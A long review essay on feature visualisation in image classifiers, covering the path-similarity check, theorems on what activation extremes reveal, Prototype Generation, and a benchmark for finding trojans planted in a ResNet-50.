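This makes unfamiliar content an unlikely explanation. But the test compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, and they all have the lighting, texture and composition of photographs. Geirhos and his co-authors acknowledge that synthesised pictures may be much further from the training data than NINCO is. That would explain why the pictures take a different route through the network, but they still wouldn't show the route that photographs take.

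Part of the difference may come from layout. The comparison treats each channel at each image position as a separate value, which gives 802,816 values in the largest layer (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions). If a channel for paws has activations of 5 on the left and 0 on the right in one image, and 0 and 5 in another, the values differ at both positions even though both images contain paws. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, whereas synthesised pictures often repeat a motif across the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would help separate differences in content from differences in layout.

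A good picture also may not have to activate a whole layer as a photograph does. Cammarata and colleagues learned a lot about curve detectors from simple line drawings, which presumably don't activate many of the other units that a photograph would. A picture can therefore correctly show what one unit detects even if the network as a whole processes it unusually. This argument is weaker for class logits, where the aim is usually to learn which intermediate features the network relies on.

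Geirhos et al. illustrate the limits of their check with an example. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They conclude that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a picture to be trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a picture of grass alone would explain the unit better but would probably score lower, because it doesn't excite the units that respond to cows. A moderately low score can therefore result from leaving out things that merely accompany the feature, and leaving them out is the main advantage of synthesis according to the Distill article.

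A score near 0 is harder to explain away, because even a picture of plain grass should have more in common with photographs of cows on grass than a photograph of an aeroplane does. This is fairly strong evidence that these class pictures don't show the intermediate steps by which Inception-V1 recognises the class in a photograph. It doesn't settle whether they show something that matters to the class logit, and pictures of hidden units would need a separate test. The researchers also note that results might differ for other networks.

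Dataset examples pass this check automatically because they are natural images, so passing doesn't show that a particular set of examples explains a unit well.

### How much the extremes reveal about a function

A better search might produce pictures that pass the check. Geirhos and his co-authors asked whether even perfect activation maximisation could guarantee that we understand a unit. They counted a unit as understood if someone who had seen its pictures could predict its activation for a new image.

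Let f(x) be the unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an image x whose d values also lie between 0 and 1. An ideal search returns

Φ_minmax(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which contains the least exciting image, the most exciting image and the activation that each produces. The user then applies a decoder D, which can be any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every image. This setting is generous in some ways, because real searches may stop at a local maximum and articles often show no picture for the minimum.

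Proposition 1 gives a baseline. A user who predicts (f_min + f_max)/2 for every image is never wrong by more than half the range:

‖f − D(Φ_minmax(f))‖_∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

where ‖·‖_∞ means the largest error over all images. This rule ignores both pictures and uses only the two activations.

Theorem 1 shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller largest error for several broad classes of function, including those that neural networks can compute. For every decoder D and every function f in the class, there is a function f′ in the same class with the same Φ_minmax for which

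‖f′ − D(Φ_minmax(f′))‖_∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a unit's activation has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1. The three functions below all fit this description and rise steadily.

| x | x¹⁰ | x | 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.25 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
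| 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.75 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x measures how closely an image resembles the perfect cat, the first unit responds only to near-perfect cats, while the third responds strongly to anything slightly cat-like, yet their pictures are identical. At x = 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 is off by about 0.5 for both functions. A prediction of 0.2 is better for the first but off by 0.8 for the third. No prediction is within 0.49 of both. The proof uses functions that stay flat over part of the interval, so that the two values are exactly 0 and 1.

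Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of deciding only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.5 the first function is close to its minimum and the third is close to its maximum, so a user who knows only the extremes cannot tell which answer is right. Geirhos and his co-authors prove that, unless f is constant, every decoder answers wrongly on at least one image for some function with the same extremes.

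The table shows what users can reliably predict if they know something else about f. The answers are the same for exact prediction and for prediction within a chosen margin of error, so one column covers both.

| What the user knows about f | Can they predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | No |
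| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises the expected loss on some data | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine (linear plus a constant in each region) | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
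| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee, though a prediction may still be right. For convex functions, which curve upwards like x¹⁰, the researchers prove that the largest error can be at least a quarter of the range. It can come close to half. For example, x and x¹⁰⁰ are both convex, but at x = 0.95 they equal 0.95 and about 0.006.

A limit on how fast the activation changes can help a lot. Suppose it can change by at most 1.2 for each unit of x. At x = 0.5 it must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, because it is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a limit of 2, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples suggest that activations in standard image classifiers can change far too fast for such a limit to help much. They should change more slowly in adversarially trained networks, although Geirhos et al. manipulated the feature visualisations of one such network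 too.

The result for affine functions is more surprising, since Erhan and colleagues had solved exactly this case in 2009. Consider two units that each have two pixels as input:

f₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

f₂ = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

f₁ and f₂ both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is fully bright and the second is dark, and their minimum of 0 when these are reversed, but when both pixels are bright, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. The picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size, because maximisation pushes every pixel to one end of its range. The 2009 method fixed the norm of the image instead, so the best image was proportional to the weights and would distinguish these two functions. Geirhos and his co-authors note that adding a regulariser could make predictions reliable for affine functions. A regulariser can therefore make a picture more informative as well as nicer to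 look at, at least for these functions.

### Do the theorems matter for trained networks?

The theorems concern worst cases. They guarantee that a misleading alternative f′ exists, but they don't establish how often training produces one. Geirhos et al. acknowledge this and leave the question open. But the alternatives are very simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why a network couldn't learn them.

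Geirhos et al. also discuss why people in earlier experiments predicted activations from pictures better than chance. They argue that an observer's expectations may happen to suit the units in the test, and that the same observer would do worse than chance on other units that have the same pictures. This trade-off would matter if training produced both sorts of unit equally often, but people's success suggests that it doesn't, at least for photographs with extreme activations. That success is evidence about average performance, so it doesn't guarantee that people can predict the activations of any particular unit.

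The choice of error measure also matters. In the one-dimensional example, a user could draw a straight line between the two extremes instead of predicting 0.5 everywhere. The table gives the errors for x¹⁰, x and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰, in that order.

| Prediction | Largest error | Average error over the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.25, 0.44 |
| Straight line | 0.70, 0, 0.70 | 0.41, 0, 0.41 |

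The straight line is better on average for all three functions, even though its largest error is worse for two of them, so knowing where the extremes lie helps somewhat for these functions. Geirhos and his co-authors say they could prove the same results for average errors, but with constants that depend on the number of inputs, which is very large for an image. The largest error can also occur on an image of static that no camera would produce, so the theorems don't by themselves show that predictions fail on photographs.

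Users normally know more than the four items in Φ_minmax. A 512-step search produces hundreds of intermediate images, and the user can record the activation for each one. In the example above, a single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish the three functions. But in the space of real images, the search follows one narrow path, and two functions can agree all along it while differing elsewhere. The researchers argue that their results extend to methods that show several highly activating images, including dataset examples, as long as the images don't narrow down the possible functions too much.

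Users often know what data the network was trained on, too. The table has a row for networks that minimise the expected loss, but the user in that row doesn't know on which data, so the proof can use different made-up data for each alternative function. If the user knew the true distribution of images and labels, and training had found the exact minimum, the data alone would determine the network's predictions for any image that occurs in that distribution, and the user wouldn't need a picture. Real training uses a limited sample and an imperfect optimiser, so knowing the data narrows the possibilities without settling the answer. Most users are in this intermediate case, which the theorems don't cover.

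The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and the researchers did a first test of this. They took 84 units of Inception-V1 for which the 2023 study had measured how well people could predict responses. They ran the search from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. Units with steadier gradients in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and people's scores. But another measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

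Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply to the theorems by comparing feature visualisation with ordinary testing. Two models can give identical answers on a test set and still differ on a future input, so test accuracy doesn't guarantee how a model will behave on unseen inputs either. Tagade and Rumbelow argue that pictures should complement such measurements, not replace them.

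The comparison is fair in the worst case. If we know nothing about a function, no finite number of measurements can determine its value at other inputs. But a test set has a statistical advantage when its images are a random sample of those the network will be given later. With 50,000 photographs, a measured accuracy of 69.1% is then probably within about 0.4 points of the true average. A picture that maximises a function isn't a random sample, so we can't make a similar estimate from it. The test set loses this advantage when future images come from a different source. A picture may then suggest a failure that the test set doesn't contain, though someone would still have to find or make suitable images to confirm it.

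### Explore with pictures, confirm with something else

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. With the baseball in the activation atlas, for example, researchers suspected a flaw from a picture and then confirmed it with tests on photographs.

Like the Distill article, Geirhos et al. recommend combining the pictures with other methods, including dataset examples, though they warn that someone can manipulate which examples activate a unit most. For the longer term, they suggest either moving away from activation maximisation altogether or building networks with enough known structure for the extremes to be informative.

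Researchers have since tried other ways to deal with the gap between synthesised pictures and photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations a picture produces inside the network to those of real images, instead of maximising one activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a feature by a distribution of images. The gap also appears in models of the brain. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that an optimised image excited a modelled face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face, but warns that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

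Geirhos and his co-authors also ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the path-similarity check on it. Tagade and Rumbelow ran the check in 2023, with the same scale from 0 to 1, on a search method they designed to keep activations close to those of photographs.

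## Prototype Generation: maximising a class logit under weak constraints, 2023

Geirhos and colleagues first circulated their path-similarity check in June 2023. Later that year, Tagade and Rumbelow, of the London start-up Leap Laboratories, responded with a method called Prototype Generation, which they presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They accepted that the Distill pictures produce unnatural activations and designed their method to make pictures that don't.

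### What counts as a prototype

Tagade and Rumbelow define a prototype of class c as an input that maximises the class logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those that natural inputs produce. To make "close" precise, they compare the prototype with an average. Let Ā_l be the average activations in layer l over all natural images that the network would assign to class c, and let A_l(x) be the activations for a single image x. A prototype P should satisfy both of these conditions for every natural image x of the class:

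Σ_l |Ā_l − A_l(P)| ≤ Σ_l |Ā_l − A_l(x)|

ρ(Ā_l, A_l(P)) ≥ ρ(Ā_l, A_l(x)) in every layer l

The bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding activations, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, as in the original check. Unlike ρ, the L1 distance depends on how large the activations are.

This definition is strict because it requires a prototype to be at least as typical of its class as the most typical photograph. But the search includes neither condition and never measures how natural the activations are. Tagade and Rumbelow instead chose its settings so that the results would come close to meeting both conditions.

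### The search

For a network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Give every pixel value a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust the pixels to reduce L_pv, the "probability variance loss", until the network considers all the classes about equally likely.
3. Normalise the image as the network expects, then scale it by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotate it by up to 180 degrees and shift it by up to half its width and height.
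4. Run the result through the network and compute the loss L = L_c + λL_hf.
5. Follow the gradient of L back to the pixels and update them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.

Steps 3 to 5 run 512 times. L_c is the negative of the class logit, so reducing it raises the logit. L_hf penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.

Tagade and Rumbelow describe L_pv and L_hf only in words and don't give λ or the length of the balancing phase, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose the formulas and both values. Judging by its name, L_pv is probably the variance of the class probabilities. With three classes at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.109, and it falls to 0 when each class has a probability of one third. Mahendran and Vedaldi's total variation penalty would serve as L_hf.

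The balancing phase is meant to stop the random starting image from favouring some classes. It can affect the prototype only by changing the image from which the main search starts, because the only logit in L_c is that of the target class.

The table compares these choices with the Distill recipe.

| | Distill recipe | Prototype Generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search over | Strengths of waves, with decorrelated colours | Pixel values |
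| Starting image | Small random values | Random pixels, then balanced |
| Penalty | None | Differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Random scaling | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Random rotation | Up to 5 degrees | Up to 180 degrees |
| Random shift | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 | Up to 112 pixels |
| Adam steps at 0.05 | 2,560 | 512 |

### What was new

Simonyan and colleagues maximised class logits ten years before "Prototype Generation", in a paper that Tagade and Rumbelow don't cite, and the Distill article lists the class logit among its objectives. Tagade and Rumbelow still present the focus on class logits as what sets prototypes apart from other feature visualisation. Random shifts and penalties on neighbouring pixels weren't new either, since Nguyen and colleagues were comparing both with Gaussian blur and other regularisers by 2016.

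The new parts are the balancing phase, the much larger transformations and, most importantly, the way of choosing them. Earlier researchers had mostly tuned their regularisers until the pictures looked good, which favours pictures that match people's expectations. Tagade and Rumbelow instead used a number computed from the network's activations.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes Prototype Generation as imposing "very weak priors" on the image. It argues that stronger priors might make features easier to recognise, but could also add plausible details that don't reflect what the network has learned.

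This is fair about the penalty and the lack of a generator, but I'm less convinced that the transformations are weak. A picture of a malamute has to excite the "malamute" logit upside down, on its side and half out of the frame, though photographs nearly always show the dog upright. If the network relies on dogs being upright, the prototype will tend not to show it. In its software documentation, Leap Labs suggests switching the transformations off for images such as brain scans, where a feature's position matters.

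### The similarity results

Tagade and Rumbelow picked 11 ImageNet classes at random and made a prototype for each from two networks, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. They approximated the class average Ā with 100 photographs per class, then measured its similarity to the prototype, the individual photographs and 100 photographs of other classes.

| | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ρ, prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
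| Mean ρ, photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean ρ, photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers where the prototype was nearer by L1 distance | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
| Layers where the prototype had the higher ρ | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |

The averages are about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for InceptionV1 on the path-similarity scale, where photographs of the same class score 1. The Distill pictures had stayed near 0 through most of InceptionV1.

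By rank correlation, the prototypes fall short of the definition in more than two fifths of ResNet-18's layers and about a third of InceptionV1's. The test is also less strict than the definition, because it compares a prototype with the photographs' average score, whereas the definition requires it to match their best score.

For three of the classes, Tagade and Rumbelow also give scores on ResNet-18 for pictures made with Lucent's version of the Distill method.

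| Class | Prototype | Lucent picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The Lucent pictures score below 0.41, the mean for photographs of other classes, so this is a large improvement. Tagade and Rumbelow attribute the low scores to the search over waves (the Fourier basis). Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the basis, because the penalty, the transformations and the starting image also differ. Testing their explanation would require running the new search with only the basis changed.

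### Tuning to the check

Tagade and Rumbelow chose the transformations by testing 125 combinations, with five options each for scaling, rotation and shifting. For each combination, they made a goldfish prototype from ResNet-18 and measured its average rank correlation with the activations of 100 goldfish photographs. They kept the combination with the highest score. These were the best five:

| Scale | Rotation | Shift (share of width and height) | Mean ρ |
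| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 180° | 0.5 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 60° | 0.1 | 0.561 |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.560 |

Passing the check therefore became the goal, although Geirhos and his co-authors had already warned that passing it does not make a picture trustworthy. When researchers select a method for its score on a check, a high score mainly confirms that the selection worked, and is weaker evidence that the pictures have the property the check was supposed to detect.

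Ordinary overfitting is a smaller concern, because the settings evidently transfer to other classes and at least one other network. Goldfish isn't among the 11 test classes, and InceptionV1's prototypes scored just as well even though that network wasn't used in the tuning. Choosing among 125 combinations also leaves far less room to exploit the measure than putting it directly into the loss would.

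The comparison with Lucent is less fair because Lucent's transformations had not been tuned for path similarity. Searching over Lucent's settings in the same way would have made it fairer.

The scores in the table are also too close together to identify a best setting. Rotations of up to 30 degrees do almost as well as rotations of up to 180, although the two ranges reflect very different assumptions about the class. Each score comes from a picture of a single class, so a difference of 0.001 could easily be due to the random start. Goldfish may also be unusually tolerant of rotation, because a fish seen from above can point in any direction.

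Tuning the settings used 100 photographs of goldfish, so the method is "data independent", as the paper's title claims, only in the sense that making a prototype requires no photographs once the settings are fixed.

### How an image can resemble an average

Prototypes may score higher than real photographs simply because they lack incidental details, such as a particular pose or background, and not because they are more natural. Such details count against a photograph when it is compared with an average.

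Suppose a layer has a paw detector at four positions, and four photographs each show one paw at a different position. Each photograph gives an activation of 4 at one position and 0 at the others, so the average across the photographs is 1 at every position.

| Image | Activations | L1 distance from the average | L1 distance from a photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 8 (another photograph) |
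| Faint paws everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 6 |
| No paw | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

The image without a paw is nearer to the average than any of the photographs with a paw. It is also nearer to each photograph than the photographs are to one another, so comparing pairs of images instead of using the average would not solve the problem. A small L1 distance can simply mean that an image produces weak activations.

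Faintness doesn't raise rank correlation in this way, but a lack of individual detail still can. Suppose, for simplicity, that ρ is an ordinary correlation and that each photograph's activations combine three unrelated patterns: one common to all photographs (20.5% of the variation), one common to the class (4.5%) and one peculiar to the photograph (75%). Averaging many photographs of the class removes the individual patterns, leaving 82% common pattern and 18% class pattern.

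For each pattern that two images share, multiply its two percentages and take the square root. The sum of these is the correlation. A photograph of the class then has a correlation with the class average of

√(0.205 × 0.82) + √(0.045 × 0.18) = 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.50

and a photograph of another class has 0.41, because it lacks the class pattern. I chose the percentages to match the ResNet-18 results. Now take a synthesised picture made up of 36% common pattern, 64% oddities of its own and no class pattern at all.

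| Image | Correlation with the class average | Correlation with one photograph of the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Picture with no class pattern | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The picture gets the same score as the real prototypes but contains nothing specific to the class. Real activations are messier, and ranks may not behave like ordinary correlations, but the example shows that a score of 0.54 alone doesn't imply that a picture resembles its class.

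The last column corresponds to the procedure of Geirhos and his co-authors, who compared images in pairs. Its values are all about half as large, so raw similarities from the two papers aren't comparable. But the order stays the same, and the picture scores about 1.5 on the path-similarity scale either way, so the original procedure would not have exposed it.

Geirhos and colleagues also left out misclassified photographs, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow describe theirs as a random selection from the class. Tagade and Rumbelow made one prototype per class instead of ten, and they compared each photograph with an average that included it. This slightly favours the photographs, which works against their own claim.

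Comparing each prototype with images of other classes would be a simple control to help separate typical activations from class-specific ones. If the flute prototype resembled the average mosquito net as closely as the mosquito net prototype did, the high scores would have little to do with the class. Tagade and Rumbelow don't report such a comparison. Their unscaled results give some reason to make one, since the three kinds of similarity stay close through most of the network and separate clearly only near the end. They also note that the prototypes surpass photographs in the early layers, where Geirhos and his co-authors had been willing to accept differences.

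Together, the results are decent evidence that prototypes avoid the strange activations that Lucent's pictures produce, but they don't establish that a prototype goes through the intermediate steps the network uses to recognise its class.

### Two predictions about photographs

Tagade and Rumbelow also used prototypes to predict mistakes on new photographs. This is a better test of the prototypes, because the predictions could have failed no matter how natural the activations were.

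ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so "Prototype Generation" predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. The paper tested this with 50 internet photographs of lighter-skinned people and 50 of darker-skinned people, keeping image quality, setting and size roughly comparable. The network recognised the gown in 72.5% of the photographs in the first group and 60% in the second. The average probability it gave to "academic gown" was 0.62 for the first group and 0.54 for the second.

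Chance could easily explain the gap in accuracy. The pooled accuracy is 66.25%, so a standard test for the difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.725 − 0.60) / √(0.6625 × 0.3375 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 1.32

If the network were equally accurate on both groups, samples of this size would differ by at least 12.5 points about one time in five (p = 0.19). The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −6 to 31 points. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 12.5 points would require about 220 photographs per group. The stated numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because 72.5% of 50 is 36.25. An accuracy of 72.5% is exactly 29 out of 40, and with 40 photographs per group the evidence for a difference would be slightly weaker.

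Tagade and Rumbelow inspected the ImageNet training photographs and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented. This makes the prediction plausible, but anyone who had looked at those photographs could have made it without a prototype. Skin colour is also risky to infer from a synthesised picture, since Wei and colleagues' lurid images suggest that its colours may depend heavily on the starting image and the regulariser.

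The other prediction concerned mortarboards, the flat caps that graduates wear. The mortarboard prototype showed a much fainter face than the gown prototype, so Tagade and Rumbelow expected the network to mistake a mortarboard for an academic gown when a face was visible. They tested this on photographs that contained no gowns.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Mean probability of "mortarboard" | Mean probability of "academic gown" |
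| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

They don't give the number of photographs, so we can't calculate how likely this gap is by chance. The percentages would fit 36 correct out of 39 without a face and 31 out of 44 with one, in which case chance would produce such a gap only about once in 80 comparisons. But the percentages would also fit 12 out of 13 without a face and the same 31 out of 44 with one, and chance would then produce such a gap about once in nine comparisons.

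Even so, I find this result more persuasive than the one about gowns, because the prediction was for a particular wrong class and the probability of that class rose fivefold. But the face itself may not be the cause, since a photograph with a face usually shows shoulders and clothing too, and the cap takes up less of the frame. Covering the face in the same photographs, or adding one to photographs without a face, would test the explanation directly. The experiment with baseball patches in the activation atlas came closer to such a test, because the researchers changed one thing in an existing photograph.

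Tagade and Rumbelow report two predictions, and both results went in the expected direction. This shows that a prototype can suggest a real weakness, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. They also didn't check whether people would have made the same predictions from Lucent's pictures or from photographs, so the study doesn't show that higher path similarity made the prototypes more useful.

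### What the method does not guarantee

Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged that they couldn't prove prototypes would give useful insights for every model and purpose. They wanted more case studies on deployed models and planned to extend the method to language and tabular data.

They also leave open the problem of networks altered to produce misleading pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had built such a network by adding a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised inputs. When it detects a synthesised input, a unit that normally responds to feathers responds to something else, such as doughnuts. The classifier was 99.49% accurate, and its training data included images from every stage of the search, starting with the initial noise.

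Natural activations in the finished image would probably give little protection against this. Prototype Generation also starts from random pixels, so a similar classifier could detect the early images and steer the search towards the wrong object long before the activations looked natural.

### Leap Labs after 2023

Leap Labs turned the method into a software package, leap-ie, for image classifiers written in PyTorch or TensorFlow. Its defaults differ from the published method. In an early version, the search started from a uniform image and skipped the balancing phase unless the user turned it on. According to later documentation on Socket's *leap-ie* page, by default the software chooses the learning rate automatically, runs for 1,500 steps and gives the neighbouring-pixel penalty a weight of zero.

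Both versions of the documentation advise users to raise that weight if a prototype looks noisy and lower it if the prototype looks blurry. Users who follow this advice are again choosing a regulariser by eye, a practice that tuning for path similarity was meant to replace.

The software also reports "entanglement", meaning other classes that share features with a prototype. Some overlap is expected, such as between cats and dogs, which both have fur. Leap Labs suggests treating unexpected overlaps as signs of where the classifier is likely to make mistakes, much as Tagade and Rumbelow did with gowns and mortarboards.

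The company's emphasis then shifted. Rumbelow, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessica mary, first introduced Leap Labs there as a start-up building "a universal interpretability engine". A later post describes its purpose as using interpretability to speed up scientific discovery from data. The 2023 paper had already mentioned that studying a model that can do something people can't might reveal patterns nobody knew about.

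By 2025 this had become the company's main published work. In *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (2025), Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, including Rumbelow, describe an automated system that combines machine learning with interpretability methods to make discoveries. *The Discovery Engine* (2025) reports that the system needs only hundreds of samples.

Other researchers have since developed *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes from the weights of a frozen network and requires no photographs. It is intended for fields such as healthcare, where privacy rules can prevent access to the training data. It describes dependence on an external data set as a limitation of prototype-based methods in general, though Prototype Generation arguably doesn't need one once someone has chosen its settings.

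No independent group appears to have repeated the similarity measurements or the two case studies. The closest thing to an outside test is the 2024 competition, for which Tagade and Rumbelow replaced the logit with a cosine objective. Casper and colleagues then measured whether people could use the resulting pictures to find faults planted in a network.

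## Finding planted faults: a test with known answers, 2023 to 2024

Tagade and Rumbelow used prototypes to predict two weaknesses of a network, but nobody knew beforehand what its weaknesses were. Trojans provide a test with known answers. A trojan is a fault that experimenters plant in a network so that a trigger feature makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. Since the experimenters know the trigger, they can check whether an explanation is right.

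Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. The test suits synthesised pictures because a collection of photographs may not contain the trigger, and then no dataset example can reveal it. In the experiments with people, by contrast, the photographs came from the same kind of collection as the test images.

### Twelve trojans and nine methods

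The researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four of each type:

- A patch trigger is a small picture laid over part of a photograph. With a smiley emoji on it, almost any photograph becomes a "bullfrog".
- A style trigger changes the texture and colours of the whole photograph. In the style of elephant skin, it becomes "ice cream".
- A natural-feature trigger is an object that happens to be in the scene. A fork can turn the answer into "cicada".

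Two of the patches and two of the styles each work on only one class of photograph. A jellybean style, for example, makes the network label a piggy bank a "ruler". The patches and styles produce the planted answer in 82% to 100% of validation photographs, but the natural features do so in only 31% to 43%.

Casper and his co-authors compared nine ways of making pictures, four of which used Lucent's feature visualisation. Two of these four maximised the logit of the trojan's target class, and the other two maximised hidden units that contribute strongly to that logit. In each pair, one adjusted the waves that make up the picture, as in the Distill method, and the other adjusted the weights of a CPPN, a small network like the one that produced the patterned fooling images of 2014.

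Most of the other methods look for a patch that makes the network classify photographs of other things as the target class. The "adversarial patch" method adjusts the patch's pixels. Two robust feature-level adversary methods create the patch with an image generator. One alters the generator's internal activations, and the other retrains the generator to produce a range of patches. SNAFUE starts from generated patches and looks for real photographs that produce similar activations in the network. TABOR, which comes from security research, searches for a trigger while penalising its size.

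The researchers made 100 pictures per trojan with each method and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. For each method, 100 people saw these pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type.

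| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Waves, hidden units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Waves, class logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, hidden units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, altered activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
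| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

### Which pictures revealed the trigger

The best result, 49%, came from showing people the output of all the methods together. Someone who knew the answer to 42% of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score on average. The best single method reached 47%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

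People shown the Distill-style pictures identified the trigger at about chance, averaging 12%. When the search used a CPPN instead of waves, with the same kind of objective and the same library, the average rose to 37%. It rose from 12% to 97% for the smiley emoji and from 10% to 83% for the fork. The class logit therefore does contain some trace of the trigger, and whether a viewer sees it can depend on how the search represents the image.

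The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Distill method, because Casper and colleagues used existing code for it, and some of their searches for hidden units failed and returned plain grey images. Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, had adjusted the method for each unit in their 2023 study. The patch methods also had an advantage on the four triggers that work on only one class, since they searched on photographs of that class. But this advantage doesn't explain the gap, because on the eight triggers that work on any photograph, waves on the class logit scored 14%, the CPPN 47% and the best generator 61%.

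Pictures of hidden units were less useful than pictures of the class logit. Casper and his co-authors suggest this is because several units usually recognise a trigger together, and many of the units they pictured had little to do with it. Anyone trying to learn about a whole network from pictures of a few units would face the same difficulty.

The natural features had the weakest effect on the network, yet people found them most easily with the generators and SNAFUE. A generator trained on photographs can easily produce a sandwich or a doughnut, and SNAFUE shows real photographs. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduced the follow-up contest, also expected strongly regularised pictures to do well because people can recognise the triggers. The benchmark therefore favours methods with a strong prior, and quite different methods might do better at finding a fault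 triggered by faint noise.

Results also varied widely between trojans, which can't be seen from the averages. With one generator method 98% of people identified the fork, and with the other only 1% did. A score that far below chance means the pictures looked more like one of the wrong options. With only 12 trojans, replacing a few triggers could change the ranking.

For comparison, the researchers tried 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each method's heatmap matched the patch's position. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The only method that consistently beat it works by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect. Unlike the synthesis methods, attribution also needs an image with the trigger in it.

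Casper and his co-authors also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method, and it was less consistent than people.

### Why styles stayed hidden

No method reliably helped people find the styles. TABOR had the highest average, 27%, but its pictures look like noise. For the jellybean style, 45% of people chose correctly, perhaps because coloured speckle looks a little more like jellybeans than like the other options. Casper and colleagues warn that multiple choice can make a failed method look successful. A picture only has to resemble the right answer more than the seven others, even if nobody would have thought of that answer unprompted.

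Part of the difficulty lies in what a patch can represent. A search for a patch typically writes the altered photograph as

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

where p is the patch and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the photograph x and 0 elsewhere. The same p goes onto every photograph. A change of style instead depends on what is already there. It gives a dog's coat and the sky behind it new textures but keeps their outlines, so no single p can reproduce it on every photograph.

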